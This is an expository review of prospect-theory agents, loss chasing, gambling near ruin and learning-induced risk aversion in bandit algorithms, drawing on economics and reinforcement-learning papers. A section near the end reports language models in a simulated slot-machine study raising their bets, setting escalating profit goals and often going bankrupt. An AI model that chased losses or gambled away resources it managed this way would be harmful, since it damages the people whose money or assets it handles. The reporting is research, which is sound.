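| +$1 | 6.3% | 37.5% | 0 |
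| $0 | 31.3% | 18.8% | 100% |
| −$1 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 0 |
| −$3 | 0 | 15.6% | 0 |
| −$5 | 0 | 3.1% | 0 |
| CPT value at the start | +0.34 | −0.71 | 0 |

The naive gambler enters expecting a small chance of a large win, as with a lottery ticket. He gets roughly the opposite, a good chance of a small win and a small chance of losing every bet. By the standards he had when he entered, he would have done better to stay away. The sophisticated gambler stays away because she knows she would leave early when winning and play on when losing.

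The precommitted plan is also slow to compute. Exhaustive search took 39 seconds for five bets and 27 hours for seven. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* therefore searches for the best distribution of final winnings first, then constructs a stopping rule that produces it. This method handled 50 bets in about seven hours, but it requires the gambler to be able to flip biased coins. Coin flips can also raise the value of the plan, as He and colleagues showed in *Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis' Casino Gambling Model*, the 2017 paper mentioned earlier. The gain is negligible in the five-bet example and about 3% with six bets, but in one two-bet case with no loss aversion and a strongly curved utility, coin flips nearly doubled the CPT value.

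If the precommitted gambler can randomize by flipping a coin, then with the standard parameters he enters even when the casino offers only a single fair bet, provided the coin makes him play less than about once in 13,000 times. At such tiny probabilities, the fitted weighting function for gains rises so much more steeply than the one for losses that it outweighs loss aversion of λ = 2.25. Tversky and Kahneman did not vouch for their formula at probabilities anywhere near that small. If γ is 0.65 for both gains and losses, no plan is worth entering for unless the casino offers at least 25 bets.

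### Agents that never stop

Barberis's gambler has only five bets, all symmetric. Ebert and Strack (2015) proved in *Until the Bitter End* that, under fairly mild conditions, a naive agent never stops gambling when it can continue indefinitely and leave at any moment.

Take a fair game whose winnings move up and down continuously, and a plan to leave on reaching either −5 or +95. Because the game is fair, the chance of reaching +95 first is 5%. With a straight-line utility and otherwise standard parameters, the plan's value is

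0.132 × 95 − 2.25 × 0.850 × 5 ≈ 2.9

so the agent starts to play. Usually it reaches −5. The plan now calls for leaving, but a new plan, to leave after losing another 5 or winning 95, again looks better than stopping. If the agent does reach +95, the same thing happens there. At every level of winnings, some plan with a small likely loss and a large unlikely gain is more attractive than leaving.

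The condition on preferences is that there must be some chance of winning p for which

w⁺(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp)

w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp)

That is, the agent must overweight a small chance of a gain, and underweight a large chance of a loss, by enough to outweigh its loss aversion. In the example, the weight on the gain is 0.132, above the required 0.106, and the weight on the loss is 0.850, below the limit of 0.894. The result does not depend on minuscule probabilities, since Ebert and Strack calculate that with a λ of 2.25 the chance of winning can be as high as 7.2%. Their proof also assumes that the kink in the utility curve is not infinitely sharp. The standard power curve fails this condition, but they treat it separately and obtain similar results.

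The theorem holds for any reference point, even one that moves over time, and for unfavourable games. If the game loses money on average and the agent must stop when its money runs out, the agent will almost surely go bankrupt. An agent with the right to buy an asset for less than its market price will never use that right. By contrast, Ebert and Strack show that under expected utility, even a risk-seeking agent with exponential utility stops if the game is unfavourable enough and its swings are small enough.

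Ebert and Strack regard these predictions as unrealistic and discuss avoiding them by dropping probability weighting, dropping naivety, or restricting the available gambles. Barberis's gambler stops partly because, near the end of five even bets, he can no longer put together a lottery-like plan. If each bet is instead on a single number at roulette, an agent with the standard parameters never stops playing, however many rounds the casino allows. A $1 bet that pays 35 to 1 with a chance of 1 in 37 loses 2.7 cents on average, but its CPT value with those parameters is about +0.16.

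The proof also assumes that the agent can't randomise. Henderson, Hobson and Tse showed in *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014) that allowing coin flips can lead a naive agent to stop voluntarily. If the best plan is to stop with some probability, the agent flips a coin, and sometimes it stops before it can plan again.

Coin flips help the naive gambler less often when the casino has a minimum stake. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* allows coin flips, fixes the stake at $1 and examines naive gamblers with various parameters over horizons of up to 20 bets. Those who enter stop after winning but never while they are behind. With one bet left, a naive gambler who is behind will always take it if the weighting function resembles the standard one, because an even chance of a further loss gets a weight below one half. The value curve also flattens over losses,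 which makes the bet more attractive.

### Agents that never start

In a companion paper, *Never, Ever Getting Started*, Ebert and Strack find that a sophisticated agent that cannot commit to a plan goes to the opposite extreme and never gambles or invests, however high the expected gains.

An agent that plans to leave at −5 or +95 will want to leave early if it reaches +94. From there, it has a 99% chance of getting to +95 and a 1% chance of falling to −5. The weighting function exaggerates that 1%, so continuing is worth only about 86 to the agent, and it would rather leave with 94. A sophisticated agent foresees at the start that it won't wait for +95. The same problem arises just below any other upper limit, so it can't trust any such plan and doesn't begin.

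This result requires arbitrarily strong overweighting of very unlikely large losses and covers only plans with a lower and an upper limit, according to *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou, 2019). That paper studies what happens when the conditions of the two extreme results don't hold. Its model has probability weighting but no reference point, and the agent decides when to stop as a price moves randomly. Depending on the parameters, both naive and sophisticated agents may start and later stop at a single threshold.

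Their definition of sophisticated behaviour suggests a way to compute it, starting from any stopping rule. At each price, the procedure compares stopping now with continuing until the rule requires stopping, and changes the rule wherever the other choice is better. It then repeats the comparison with the new rule. A rule that no longer changes is an equilibrium, because an agent that expects to follow it later has no reason to deviate now. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a price that follows a one-dimensional random process and under mild conditions on the objective, repeating this procedure can produce every equilibrium. There can be many, so the result may depend on the initial rule. One round is sometimes enough to reach an equilibrium from the naive rule.

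Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, apply the idea to casino-style problems with a fixed number of bets. In each round of their procedure, a naive agent observes what it actually did, assumes it will do the same later, and re-optimises only its current choice at each point. With T bets, the naive strategy becomes the sophisticated one after at most T − 1 rounds. Hu and Zhou use the number of rounds to measure time inconsistency, and find that stronger probability weighting requires more rounds.

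Even in a finite casino, a sophisticated gambler usually stays out. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* computes strategies for four sets of parameters with ten bets. The precommitted gambler enters in three cases, but the sophisticated gambler enters in only one, where γ is 0.95 and there is little distortion to cause a reversal.

### Which type is a learning agent?

The training method largely determines which of the three types a CPT agent resembles. CPT-SPSA and Lepel and Barakat's policy gradient both score whole runs from the start, and neither checks whether the agent would prefer a different policy halfway through. If the designer freezes the parameters and deploys the policy, the agent is precommitted. If the policy is randomised, the program executes whichever action it draws.

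An agent can easily lose that commitment by replanning. Many planning agents use a simulator to find the best sequence of actions from the current state, execute the first action and then plan again. For an agent that maximises its mean return, replanning is harmless and often helpful, because it corrects for errors in the simulator. With a CPT objective, replanning makes the agent naive by construction. In Barberis's casino, such an agent would start with a plan worth +0.34 but follow a course of action worth −0.71, even with a perfect simulator and unlimited computing power. Retraining the policy mid-task could have the same effect if the designer treats the current state as a new starting point.

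An agent that works backwards using the CPT value of the final total is called sophisticated. It is consistent, but it can do badly. In the earlier two-step task, working backwards led to the worst of the four plans. Hu and Zhou's procedure reaches the same kind of policy by repeated adjustment. An agent that learns from experience would also need enough runs from every intermediate state to estimate a CPT value there. Nested objectives also make an agent consistent, but it then maximises something other than the CPT value of the final total.

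### Exploiting a naive agent

A trader who knows a naive agent's preferences can take money from it without risk. In the first example, the agent might own a ticket that pays 240 if the first stage succeeds. The trader offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 10% chance of 1,000 if the first stage succeeds. The agent values its own ticket at 45 and the trader's at 55, so it accepts.

If the first stage fails, both tickets are worthless. If it succeeds, the agent now values its new ticket at only 186, so when the trader offers to buy it back for 200, the agent accepts again. It ends up with 200 when its original ticket would have paid 240, and the trader keeps the difference of 40. The agent agreed to both trades because each looked like an improvement at the time. The trader can repeat the scheme whenever the situation arises.

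This kind of loss can occur without a dishonest trader. Ebert and Strack emphasise that nobody manipulates their naive gambler, who goes bankrupt in an ordinary unfavourable game.

The trader cannot trick the other two types of agent into a result that is worse in every case. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would sell the second ticket for 200. Accepting the swap would therefore mean exchanging a 10% chance of 240 for a 10% chance of 200, so it refuses. A precommitted agent accepts the swap and then declines to sell, so it keeps the 1% chance of 1,000 that it preferred at the start. The mean payoff is much lower than the original ticket's (10 against 24), but the agent accepts this because of its taste for long shots.

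Exploitability is therefore more an objection to naive replanning than to probability weighting. Philosophers call the policy of sticking to an earlier plan resolute choice. Its critics ask why an agent that has reached the second stage, and would now rather have 200 than its ticket, should act on a preference it no longer holds. A defender can answer that the agent evaluated the whole gamble, including the 90% risk of getting nothing, and that this risk still matters after the agent has survived it. A program with frozen parameters can follow this policy without difficulty, though people may find it hard.

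The designer of an agent with distorted probabilities has to choose a starting point for its plan as well as a reference point. In the casino example the plan starts at the entrance, but a traffic controller or a trading program may run for years without an obvious starting point. The choice can change what the agent does. In the first example, an agent switched on before the first stage and committed to its plan holds out for 1,000, while an identical agent switched on at the second stage takes the 240, even though both face the same options with the same odds. An expected-return agent would behave the same way in either case.

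## When does an agent facing losses gamble to recover them?

The starting point also affects an agent's choices after it has won or lost. Suppose a CPT agent with the standard parameters measures gains and losses from where it began and has lost 100. It can stop there or take a coin flip that would leave it at 0 or −200. Stopping has a CPT value of −129. The flip has a value of 0.454 × −238, or −108, so the agent takes it.

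The agent would still take the bet if the chance of losing were as high as 64%, even though the bet would then lose 28 on average. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, which means taking bad bets when behind for a chance to break even or escape ruin.

The flattening of the gain-loss curve would by itself make an agent facing losses accept a gamble with up to a 54% chance of losing, and probability weighting accounts for its willingness to accept worse odds. Loss aversion doesn't cause this behaviour, since its coefficient λ cancels out when no outcome is above the reference point.

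Since the curve is a power function, the 64% limit applies to double-or-nothing bets of any size. An agent that keeps taking bets with a 64% chance of losing has an 11% chance of losing five in a row, which would turn its loss of 100 into a loss of 3,200. It would also take long shots, risking up to 20 for a 5% chance of winning back the 100, when a fair stake would be about 5.

Suppose the agent resets its reference point to its current position. The past loss no longer counts, so the same bet becomes the earlier flip between +100 and −100, which has a CPT value of −35. The agent refuses it, this time because of loss aversion.

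### Four rules for the reference point

Whether the agent gambles therefore depends on how it updates its reference point. The table shows the same agent, 100 down and facing the same fair flip, under four rules:

| Reference point | Value of stopping | Value of the flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level (0) | −129 | −108 | gamble |
| Latest level (−100) | 0 | −35 | stop |
| Target (+100) | −238 | −225 | gamble |
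| Expected result (here −50) | −70.4 | −70.8 | stop, narrowly |

With a target of +100, the agent gambles even though a win would still leave it below the target. The further a target is above the agent's likely results, the more often the agent is choosing between losses.

The last row covers agents that compare results with what they expected. In the best-known model of this kind, which Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006, people compare an outcome with the whole range of results they recently expected. The table simplifies that range to a single figure. An agent that expected to finish at 0 would gamble. Once its expectations have fallen by about half of the loss, it is almost indifferent, and if they fall further, it stops gambling. How quickly expectations adjust can therefore determine whether the agent chases a loss.

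Some training methods determine whether past losses count without the designer choosing a rule. When CPT-SPSA or the policy gradient is applied to the total reward with a fixed reference point, that total includes every past loss. The nested objective counts only future rewards, so the agent has no reason to gamble to recover past losses.

A fixed starting point also changes how the agent treats gains. At its reference point, the agent will risk 100 on a coin flip only if the prize is at least 274. If it is already 100 behind, a prize of 74 is enough. If it is 100 ahead, it needs about 168, because the earlier gain would absorb the loss.

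Chen, Epstein and Zhang (2022), in *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses between gambles with the same mean but different variances. The agent has an S-shaped utility for its final total, scaled by the square root of the number of bets, and doesn't distort probabilities. If the reference point is the common mean and the agent knows all the odds, a nearly optimal strategy for a long series is to pick the gamble with the highest variance when the running total is at or below zero, and the one with the lowest variance when it is above zero.

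The agent may keep switching between the two gambles forever, even though it has nothing left to learn. If their standard deviations are 1 and 2, the formulas imply that it picks the riskier one about a third of the time in the long run. It finishes ahead two thirds of the time, usually by a little, and behind one third of the time, usually by more. The proof requires a specific relationship between the agent's loss aversion and the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the exact rule may not hold for the standard curve.

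Here the agent gambles when behind because it planned to from the start, whereas Barberis's gambler, who does distort probabilities, planned to leave when behind but then changed his mind and kept gambling.

### How people behave after losses

Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson reported experiments with real money in their 1990 article *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*. People took more risk after a gain, which Thaler and Johnson called the house money effect. After a loss, people were especially attracted to bets that gave them a chance to break even. Other researchers have found that people become more cautious after losing.

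Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argued that findings of more risk-taking after losses and findings of less can both be right, depending on whether the loss is on paper or has been realised. A loss is realised when money moves from one account to another. In his first experiment, participants made four investments in a row. After the third, those in one group who had lost money paid the experimenter in cash, while those in the other group were only told their balance. People who had paid their losses invested less in the fourth round than before, and people with paper losses invested more.

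In *Closing a mental account*, Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020) repeated this experiment with 203 people. In each round, participants could invest up to €2 on the roll of a die. One number out of six paid seven times the stake, and the other five lost it. Among people who had lost money, those with paper losses invested 16 cents more than those with realised losses. This gap was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the 38 cents in the original experiment. People did invest less after realising a loss, but they did not invest more after a paper loss. The effect was clearer among people who were ahead, who invested 22 cents more if their gains were still on paper.

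These bets returned about 17% on average, so investing more after a loss raised the expected return. The experiments show how a loss changes people's willingness to take risks, but they don't show people accepting bad odds to recover the loss.

Loss chasing also depends on the bet's odds and payoffs. In two further experiments with 304 people in total, Merkle and colleagues replaced the long shot with symmetric bets or with bets that usually won a little and occasionally lost a lot. They found no significant difference between paper and realised results, and no loss chasing. They attribute this to the wins being more probable but too small to let people break even. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, also studied bets with small, likely wins and found that people took less risk after a loss, whether or not it had been realised.

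A CPT agent with a fixed starting point would behave differently. As the 64% limit shows, it takes symmetric bets when behind, even at somewhat unfavourable odds, and even if a win wouldn't recover all its losses. A designer who uses the standard formula to predict people's behaviour may therefore predict loss chasing where people don't chase.

Wanting to break even doesn't always lead people to take more risk. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, an analysis of individual horse-race bets, found that bettors took less risk after losses but still preferred to break even.

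Researchers have tried to use realisation to discourage loss chasing. In *A Clean Slate*, Zhang, Imas and Clark (2024) analysed the bets of 689 people who had gambled in the past year. They gave everyone an imaginary $10 to bet on a simulated gambling website. Each bet had a one in three chance of paying two and a half times the stake, so it lost money on average. After six bets, half of the participants withdrew their remaining money and deposited it on a second website, while the others only saw their balance.

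Cashing out made people without gambling problems bet a smaller share of their money, but had no significant effect on people who had gambling problems or were at risk of them. Participants received a flat fee regardless of their results, so the losses they were supposed to accept were not real. For some field evidence, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of a Swiss casino by Flepp and two co-authors. Visitors took more risk after losing during a visit, but took less risk on their next visit if they had lost on the previous one.

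For predicting people's choices, a reference point that resets when a session ends or money changes hands seems to fit these results better than one that never resets or resets after every step, although it may fit problem gamblers poorly.

### Bad bets that are rational for the gambler

An agent without prospect-theory preferences can also gamble when behind. Suppose a company owes its creditors 100 and has only 60 left. If the owner closes it, the creditors get the 60 and she gets nothing. She could instead stake the 60 on a project that has a 30% chance of returning 150 and otherwise returns nothing. The project's mean return is 45, so it loses money on average. But if it succeeds, she keeps 50 after paying the debt, and if it fails, she still gets nothing. Her expected payoff rises from 0 to 15, while the creditors' falls from 60 to 30.

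Limited liability can lead an owner facing losses to gamble even if she has no taste for risk, because she can lose no more than her stake and someone else bears the rest. In 1994, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the same reasoning to war. A leader who will lose office after a defeat may prolong a losing war, since further losses can't make the leader much worse off.

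A reward function can create the same incentive. If an agent's score can't fall below some floor, or a run ends at failure with no penalty, an agent close to the floor has little to lose. Ordinary training to maximise expected return will teach it to take bad bets there.

### A risk-neutral agent near ruin

In Yujiao Chen's 2026 model, the agent gambles in some environments even though it is penalised for failure. The agent has a stock of a resource, such as money. If the stock reaches zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty and the task ends permanently. At each step, it can take a safe action, which changes the stock by a known amount, or a risky one, which either raises or lowers it. The reward is the change in the stock, and the agent maximises its expected discounted return.

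In a growing environment, both actions raise the stock on average, and the risky one raises it more. In one example, the safe action adds 1. The risky action has a 65% chance of adding 24 and otherwise subtracts 30, for a mean gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95, so playing the risky action forever would be worth 5.1/0.05 = 102 if ruin were impossible. If ruined, the agent would lose these future gains and incur a penalty of 100. It therefore takes the safe action in the 30 states closest to ruin.

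In a declining environment both actions lower the stock on average, and the risky one lowers it more. In Chen's example, the safe action takes away 16, while the risky one adds 30 with a 40% chance and otherwise takes away 50. Ruin is eventually certain and carries a penalty of 100,000. The agent mostly plays safe but gambles in the 16 states closest to ruin, where the safe action would ruin it on the next step. A win there postpones ruin, and discounting reduces the weight of a later penalty. In all 69 declining environments Chen tested, the optimal policy gambled in the states closest to ruin.

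Chen compares this reversal to the reflection effect. The behaviour is similar, but the value curves differ from prospect theory's. Under prospect theory, people take risks among losses because the curve is convex there, meaning it gets steeper as losses shrink. In Chen's model, the agent's risk-taking depends instead on which jumps end in ruin. In growing environments, its value function is S-shaped and convex near ruin, yet the agent plays safe there. In declining environments, the function is concave overall, yet the agent gambles near ruin.

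### Loss sensitivity without loss aversion

The model also produces something like λ. Chen divides the fall in the state's value after a losing risky move by the rise after a winning one. In growing environments this ratio settles at a constant L far from ruin. Let p be the chance of a win, d the discount factor and k the size of a loss divided by the size of a win. Then

L = (z^(−k) − 1) / (1 − z)

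where z is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

d × [p × z + (1 − p) × z^(−k)] = 1

This follows from a state's shortfall, which is how far its value falls below what it would be if ruin were impossible. Far from ruin, each win multiplies the shortfall by z and each loss multiplies it by z^(−k). The second equation sets today's shortfall equal to the discounted average of tomorrow's. With equal wins and losses, a 65% chance of winning and a discount factor of 0.95, z is 0.467. A win therefore removes 0.53 of the shortfall and a loss adds 1.14 times the shortfall, so L, the ratio of the loss's effect to the win's, is 2.14. Making losses a quarter larger than wins raises L to 2.23.

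That is very close to the standard λ of 2.25, but L varies widely with the odds. With equal wins and losses, it is 1.55 if the chance of winning is 55% and 4.34 if it is 80%. An agent with a high L can also still take risks. Far from ruin, the rise and the fall in value both shrink towards zero, so their ratio can stay above 2 but barely affect the choice, and the agent always takes the risky action. Chen warns against reading the ratio as an estimate of the psychological λ.

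Chen computed optimal policies for 495 combinations of parameters. The formula matched the ratio with a median error of 0.14% in the 343 growing environments used to test it. In a separate set of 48 combinations where losses were larger than wins, the possibility of ruin always contributed more to the excess of L over 1 than the difference in size between losses and wins did.

Chen links this to evidence that people's measured loss aversion depends on the sizes of the gains and losses on offer. But in Chen's formula, L rises when losses are larger relative to wins, while Walasek and Stewart found the opposite, with λ highest when the range of gains was larger than the range of losses.

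An agent can learn these policies by trial and error. Chen trained a Q-learning agent for 500,000 episodes in each of the two example environments, starting each episode from a random state. The learned values correlated with the exact values at 0.98 in the growing environment and 1.00 in the declining one, and the agent learned both the caution and the gambling near ruin. Adding random noise to the size of each move changed L by less than 10%, even when the noise's standard deviation was half the size of a loss.

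These results cover one resource, two actions and one point of ruin. Chen leaves deep reinforcement learning and more complex tasks to later work. Chen claims only that the possibility of ruin is enough to produce such behaviour, not that it explains human loss aversion. Even so, the results are a reason not to infer a prospect-theory objective from an agent's cautious or desperate behaviour.

### Loss chasing by language models

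Language models can also bet more after losing, even without an explicit reference point. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the stake. Each bet lost 10% on average, so not playing had the highest expected return. The models began with $100 and could stop at any time. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could choose any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100.

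Between 0 and 3.1% of each model's games ended in bankruptcy with fixed bets, compared with 5% to 72% with variable bets. After a single loss in the variable games, the models raised the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58%.

That figure overstates the chasing, as Lee and colleagues recognise, because a loss shrinks the balance, so the same stake becomes a larger share of it. A model that bets $30 out of $100, loses, and bets $30 again has raised its share by 43%. The models also raised their share by 28% after a win, so part of the pattern may be a general drift towards larger bets.

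A further experiment, by Lee and colleagues, gives more direct evidence about decisions after a loss. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, progressively more control over its stake. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the stake was fixed at $70, in 5% when it chose a stake of up to $70 once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round under the same limit. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped after its first loss. Being able to change the stake clearly made it play longer, but this doesn't establish that it was trying to recover its losses.

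In another game, the models chose between stopping and three losing gambles. Prompts that asked them to set their own profit goal increased the share of games that ended in bankruptcy from about 19% to 36%, and the models often raised their goal during play. This resembles the target rule, but with a target that rises as the agent approaches it. A prompt that only asked the models to maximise their reward had no such effect in this game.

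In the slot-machine game, telling a model to maximise expected value narrowed the difference between fixed and variable betting, which is some evidence against a firm preference for getting even. Showing the models an example of a player who raised his bets had little effect in most cases. This suggests that they weren't just copying the prompt, though they could still be copying gamblers described in their training data. All six models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

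### Finding the cause in a particular agent

An agent that bets more as its balance falls could be measuring losses from its starting point, exploiting a floor on its losses or trying to postpone ruin. One way to separate the first explanation from the other two is to offer the same bets to two copies of the agent that have the same balance but different histories. For example, one copy could start with 100 and lose 30, while the other starts with 70. An agent that maximises expected return should treat the two situations alike, whether it faces a floor or the possibility of ruin. A CPT agent whose reference point is its starting balance may gamble only after losing the 30.

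The test works only if the policy can distinguish the two histories. If the network's only input is the current balance, both copies will act identically, even if the policy was trained with a CPT objective. In that case, the experimenter would have to train separate agents from different starting balances and compare them at $70. With a language model, the experimenter can describe the $70 either as an opening balance or as what remains after a loss.

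Another way is to change what happens at zero. Making the agent repay its debts in full removes limited liability, and letting it continue after reaching zero, with no special penalty, removes the incentive to postpone ruin. A CPT agent that is behind its reference point may keep gambling after both changes. Making the safe action profitable also helps, because Chen's agent should then switch from gambling to caution near ruin, while a CPT agent may keep gambling if the safe gains are too small to bring it back to its reference point.

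The remedy depends on why the agent gambles. Resetting the reference point can stop a CPT agent from chasing its losses, but it doesn't help when an agent gambles because a floor limits its losses. That agent needs a reward function that penalizes it for its full losses. If the agent is only postponing a certain catastrophe, gambling is the best policy for its task, so the designer has to change the task, for example by adding a safe action that leads away from ruin.

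## Why do learners with no risk preference come to avoid risk?

An agent may also avoid risk because of how it collects its data. Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two options, called "arms" in bandit problems. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The risky arm gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, but the learner doesn't know these odds. It starts with the risky arm and switches permanently to the safe arm once its average reward from the risky arm falls below 0.

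The two arms have the same mean and the learner looks only at averages, so it has no preference about risk. But half of all such learners leave the risky arm after one draw, because that draw pays −1. For an even number of draws n, the share that has stayed throughout is

(number of ways to get n/2 wins in n draws) / 2^n

which is 25% after 10 draws and 8% after 100, and keeps falling towards zero.

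Every learner that has stopped drawing from the risky arm underestimates it. Half of all learners stop after one draw with an estimate of −1, and they never collect the data that would correct it. The 8% still drawing after 100 rounds overestimate the arm by about 0.12 on average, but they will keep sampling, which will correct the error. Across all learners, the average estimate is about −0.56, although the true mean is 0.

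Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one. They argue that it biases learners against new options as well as risky ones. It weakens when learners adapt more slowly or less precisely. If the learners above had to draw ten times before deciding, 38% would leave at that point, compared with the 75% of original learners who have left by then. But they would also spend ten draws on an arm that really is bad.

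### Gains, losses and skewed payoffs

In 1996, James March showed in simulations that simple learners come to prefer the less risky option among gains. Among losses, they took more risk at first, but this tendency faded with experience. *Learning to deal with risk* reports related simulations in which learners became risk averse on average, more strongly for gains than for losses, and much more often when one option was certain. These results match part of the pattern Kahneman and Tversky found, even though the learners had no gain-loss curve.

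The difference between gains and losses depends on the learning rule, however. A learner that only compares average payoffs behaves the same if every payoff falls by 100, so it avoids risk among losses as much as among gains. The hot stove effect alone therefore can't explain the reflection effect. In 2015, the psychologist Jerker Denrell proposed a different learning explanation for the reflection effect. According to his summary, *Learning Explanation of Prospect Theory*, an algorithm designed only to predict accurately can produce an S-shaped curve because it accounts for how reliable extreme observations are.

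*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) showed that, because of the hot stove effect, even a risk-neutral learner with an optimal learning policy may come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble with the same mean. An optimal learner keeps trying the gamble after some bad results, since it may be better than it looks. But once the learner's estimate is low enough, it expects to earn less from another try than from the sure thing, and later rewards are discounted, so at some point it is right to stop. When the two options have the same mean, bad luck can push the estimate past that point, and the learner can't correct the estimate because it no longer tries the gamble. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) similarly concludes that a risk-neutral player of a two-armed bandit can be right to pay more attention to bad outcomes than to good ones.

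Denrell also found that the bias can change sign. If the risky arm's payoffs are negatively skewed, with frequent small wins and rare large losses, learners may come to seek risk. The rule from the first example shows why. All three risky arms below have a mean of 0:

| Payoffs of the risky arm | Still choosing it after 1 draw | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, even odds | 50% | 31% | 25% |
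| +1 (90%) or −9 (10%) | 90% | 59% | 39% |
| +9 (10%) or −1 (90%) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A small sample from the second arm usually contains no loss, so the arm looks better than it is. People who learn the odds from a few button presses are misled in the same way. In this example the arm attracts learners only temporarily, because they eventually draw the large loss and most then stop choosing that arm.

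In 2002 Yael Niv and three colleagues found risk aversion in simulated bees whose learning rules had evolved to collect as much nectar as possible. The bees had no curved utility for nectar. Some became risk averse even though they had evolved where no flower was risky, so their caution is hard to explain as an adaptation to risk.

### When the learner only samples less

Real learners rarely abandon an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains even if a bad result only reduces later sampling. In the paper's example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws twice, then draws ten more times if the average is positive and once more if it is negative. At the end, it averages all its draws.

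If the first two draws average +1, ten more draws with an expected payoff of 0 each bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single extra draw brings it up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the final average is too low. Its expected value is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below zero. The error grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so learners underestimate the riskier of two options more. A learner that sampled more after bad results would have the opposite bias.

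Bayesian learners, who start with a correct prior about the arm and allow for the size of their sample, have beliefs that are right on average. But Denrell proved that, for normal payoffs and priors, most of them still end up below the prior mean if they sample more when their first impression is better. The minority who end up above it are further away, which balances the average. A designer who trains a single agent is therefore more likely to get one that underrates the arm than one that overrates it, even with perfect updating.

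### A theorem about ε-greedy

ε-greedy, the most widely taught exploration rule in reinforcement learning, has the same problem. In round t, it picks an arm at random with probability ε(t), and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average payoff so far. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) analysed how ε-greedy chooses between arms with equal means.

They define risk attitudes by what an algorithm does in the long run. It is risk-neutral if it ends up choosing arms with equal means equally often, and risk-averse if it chooses the less risky one more often. One arm is less risky than another if every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would prefer it. A perfectly risk-averse algorithm chooses the least risky of the best arms with probability approaching 1.

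The theorem says that ε-greedy is perfectly risk-averse under these conditions:

- The exploration rate ε(t) shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. The schedule ε(t) = 1/t qualifies.
- One arm pays a fixed amount, and no other arm has a higher mean.
- The other arms have continuous payoffs, distributed symmetrically around their means. (The result also holds for payoffs of +1 or −1.)

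The first condition ensures that the algorithm tries every arm infinitely often and eventually finds the arm with the best mean. In the limit, its risk aversion therefore affects only how it chooses between arms tied for the best mean.

The proof sets the safe payoff to 0 and tracks the running total of the risky arm's payoffs. The algorithm chooses the risky arm in nearly every round while this total is positive, so the total keeps changing. When the total is negative, the algorithm draws the risky arm only when it explores, so the total rarely changes. With ε(t) = 1/t, a learner whose total stays negative makes, on average, fewer than four exploratory draws of the risky arm in the first 1,000 rounds and fewer than four more in the next 999,000.

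The total is thus a random walk that moves quickly above zero and slowly below it. A symmetric walk with continuous steps has only about a 1/√(πn) chance of staying positive for n steps, or 5.6% for 100 steps. (The first example gives 8% because a tie at zero keeps the learner on the risky arm.) Because the walk soon falls back from above zero but takes far longer to complete the same number of steps below it, the chance of finding the total above zero goes to zero as time passes.

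Many practical agents keep ε constant, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the same picture gives an estimate. Each draw of the risky arm has a mean of 0, so the running total also averages 0. If it travels further on the positive side, it has to be there less often to compensate. Over a long run, the typical distance on each side is proportional to the square root of the share of rounds in which the total moves. With ε fixed at 10%, the total moves in 95% of rounds above zero and in 5% below, so

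time above : time below = √0.05 : √0.95

and the risky arm has the higher average only about 19% of the time. With ε at 1%, it is about 7%. The average payoff itself converges to the correct value of 0, but it usually sits slightly below, and the algorithm responds only to which arm is ahead.

### Where the conditions fail

Haupt and Narayanan's later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (2026), gives the fullest account of their simulations. They ran each setting 100 times, with ε(t) = 1/t unless they note otherwise.

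When no arm was completely safe, the algorithm still preferred narrower payoff ranges to wider ones across the three arms, but it didn't settle on one arm. When the risky payoffs followed an exponential distribution, it settled on the safe arm. (The paper describes this distribution's mean as equal to the safe payoff of 10, but gives its rate as 10, which would normally imply a mean of 0.1.) An exponential distribution is asymmetric, with many low values and a few very high ones. It therefore resembles the third arm in the table, where one would expect avoidance anyway, so a negatively skewed arm would have been a harder test.

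In the most important simulation for practice, the risky arm had the higher mean. It paid between −1 and 1.2, with an average of 0.1, while the safe arm always paid 0. After 1,000 rounds, the algorithm still chose the safe arm more than half the time. The algorithm does find the best arm in the limit, but that is of little use to a designer who will run it for a few thousand rounds.

Haupt and Narayanan suggest that a recommender system could favour a platform's own brand for this reason, if the platform has more precise measurements of how much customers like that brand than it has for other brands. A lending algorithm could likewise turn down applicants from groups with more variable credit histories, even when they are as likely to repay as other applicants. These are predictions from the model, since Haupt and Narayanan tested no deployed system.

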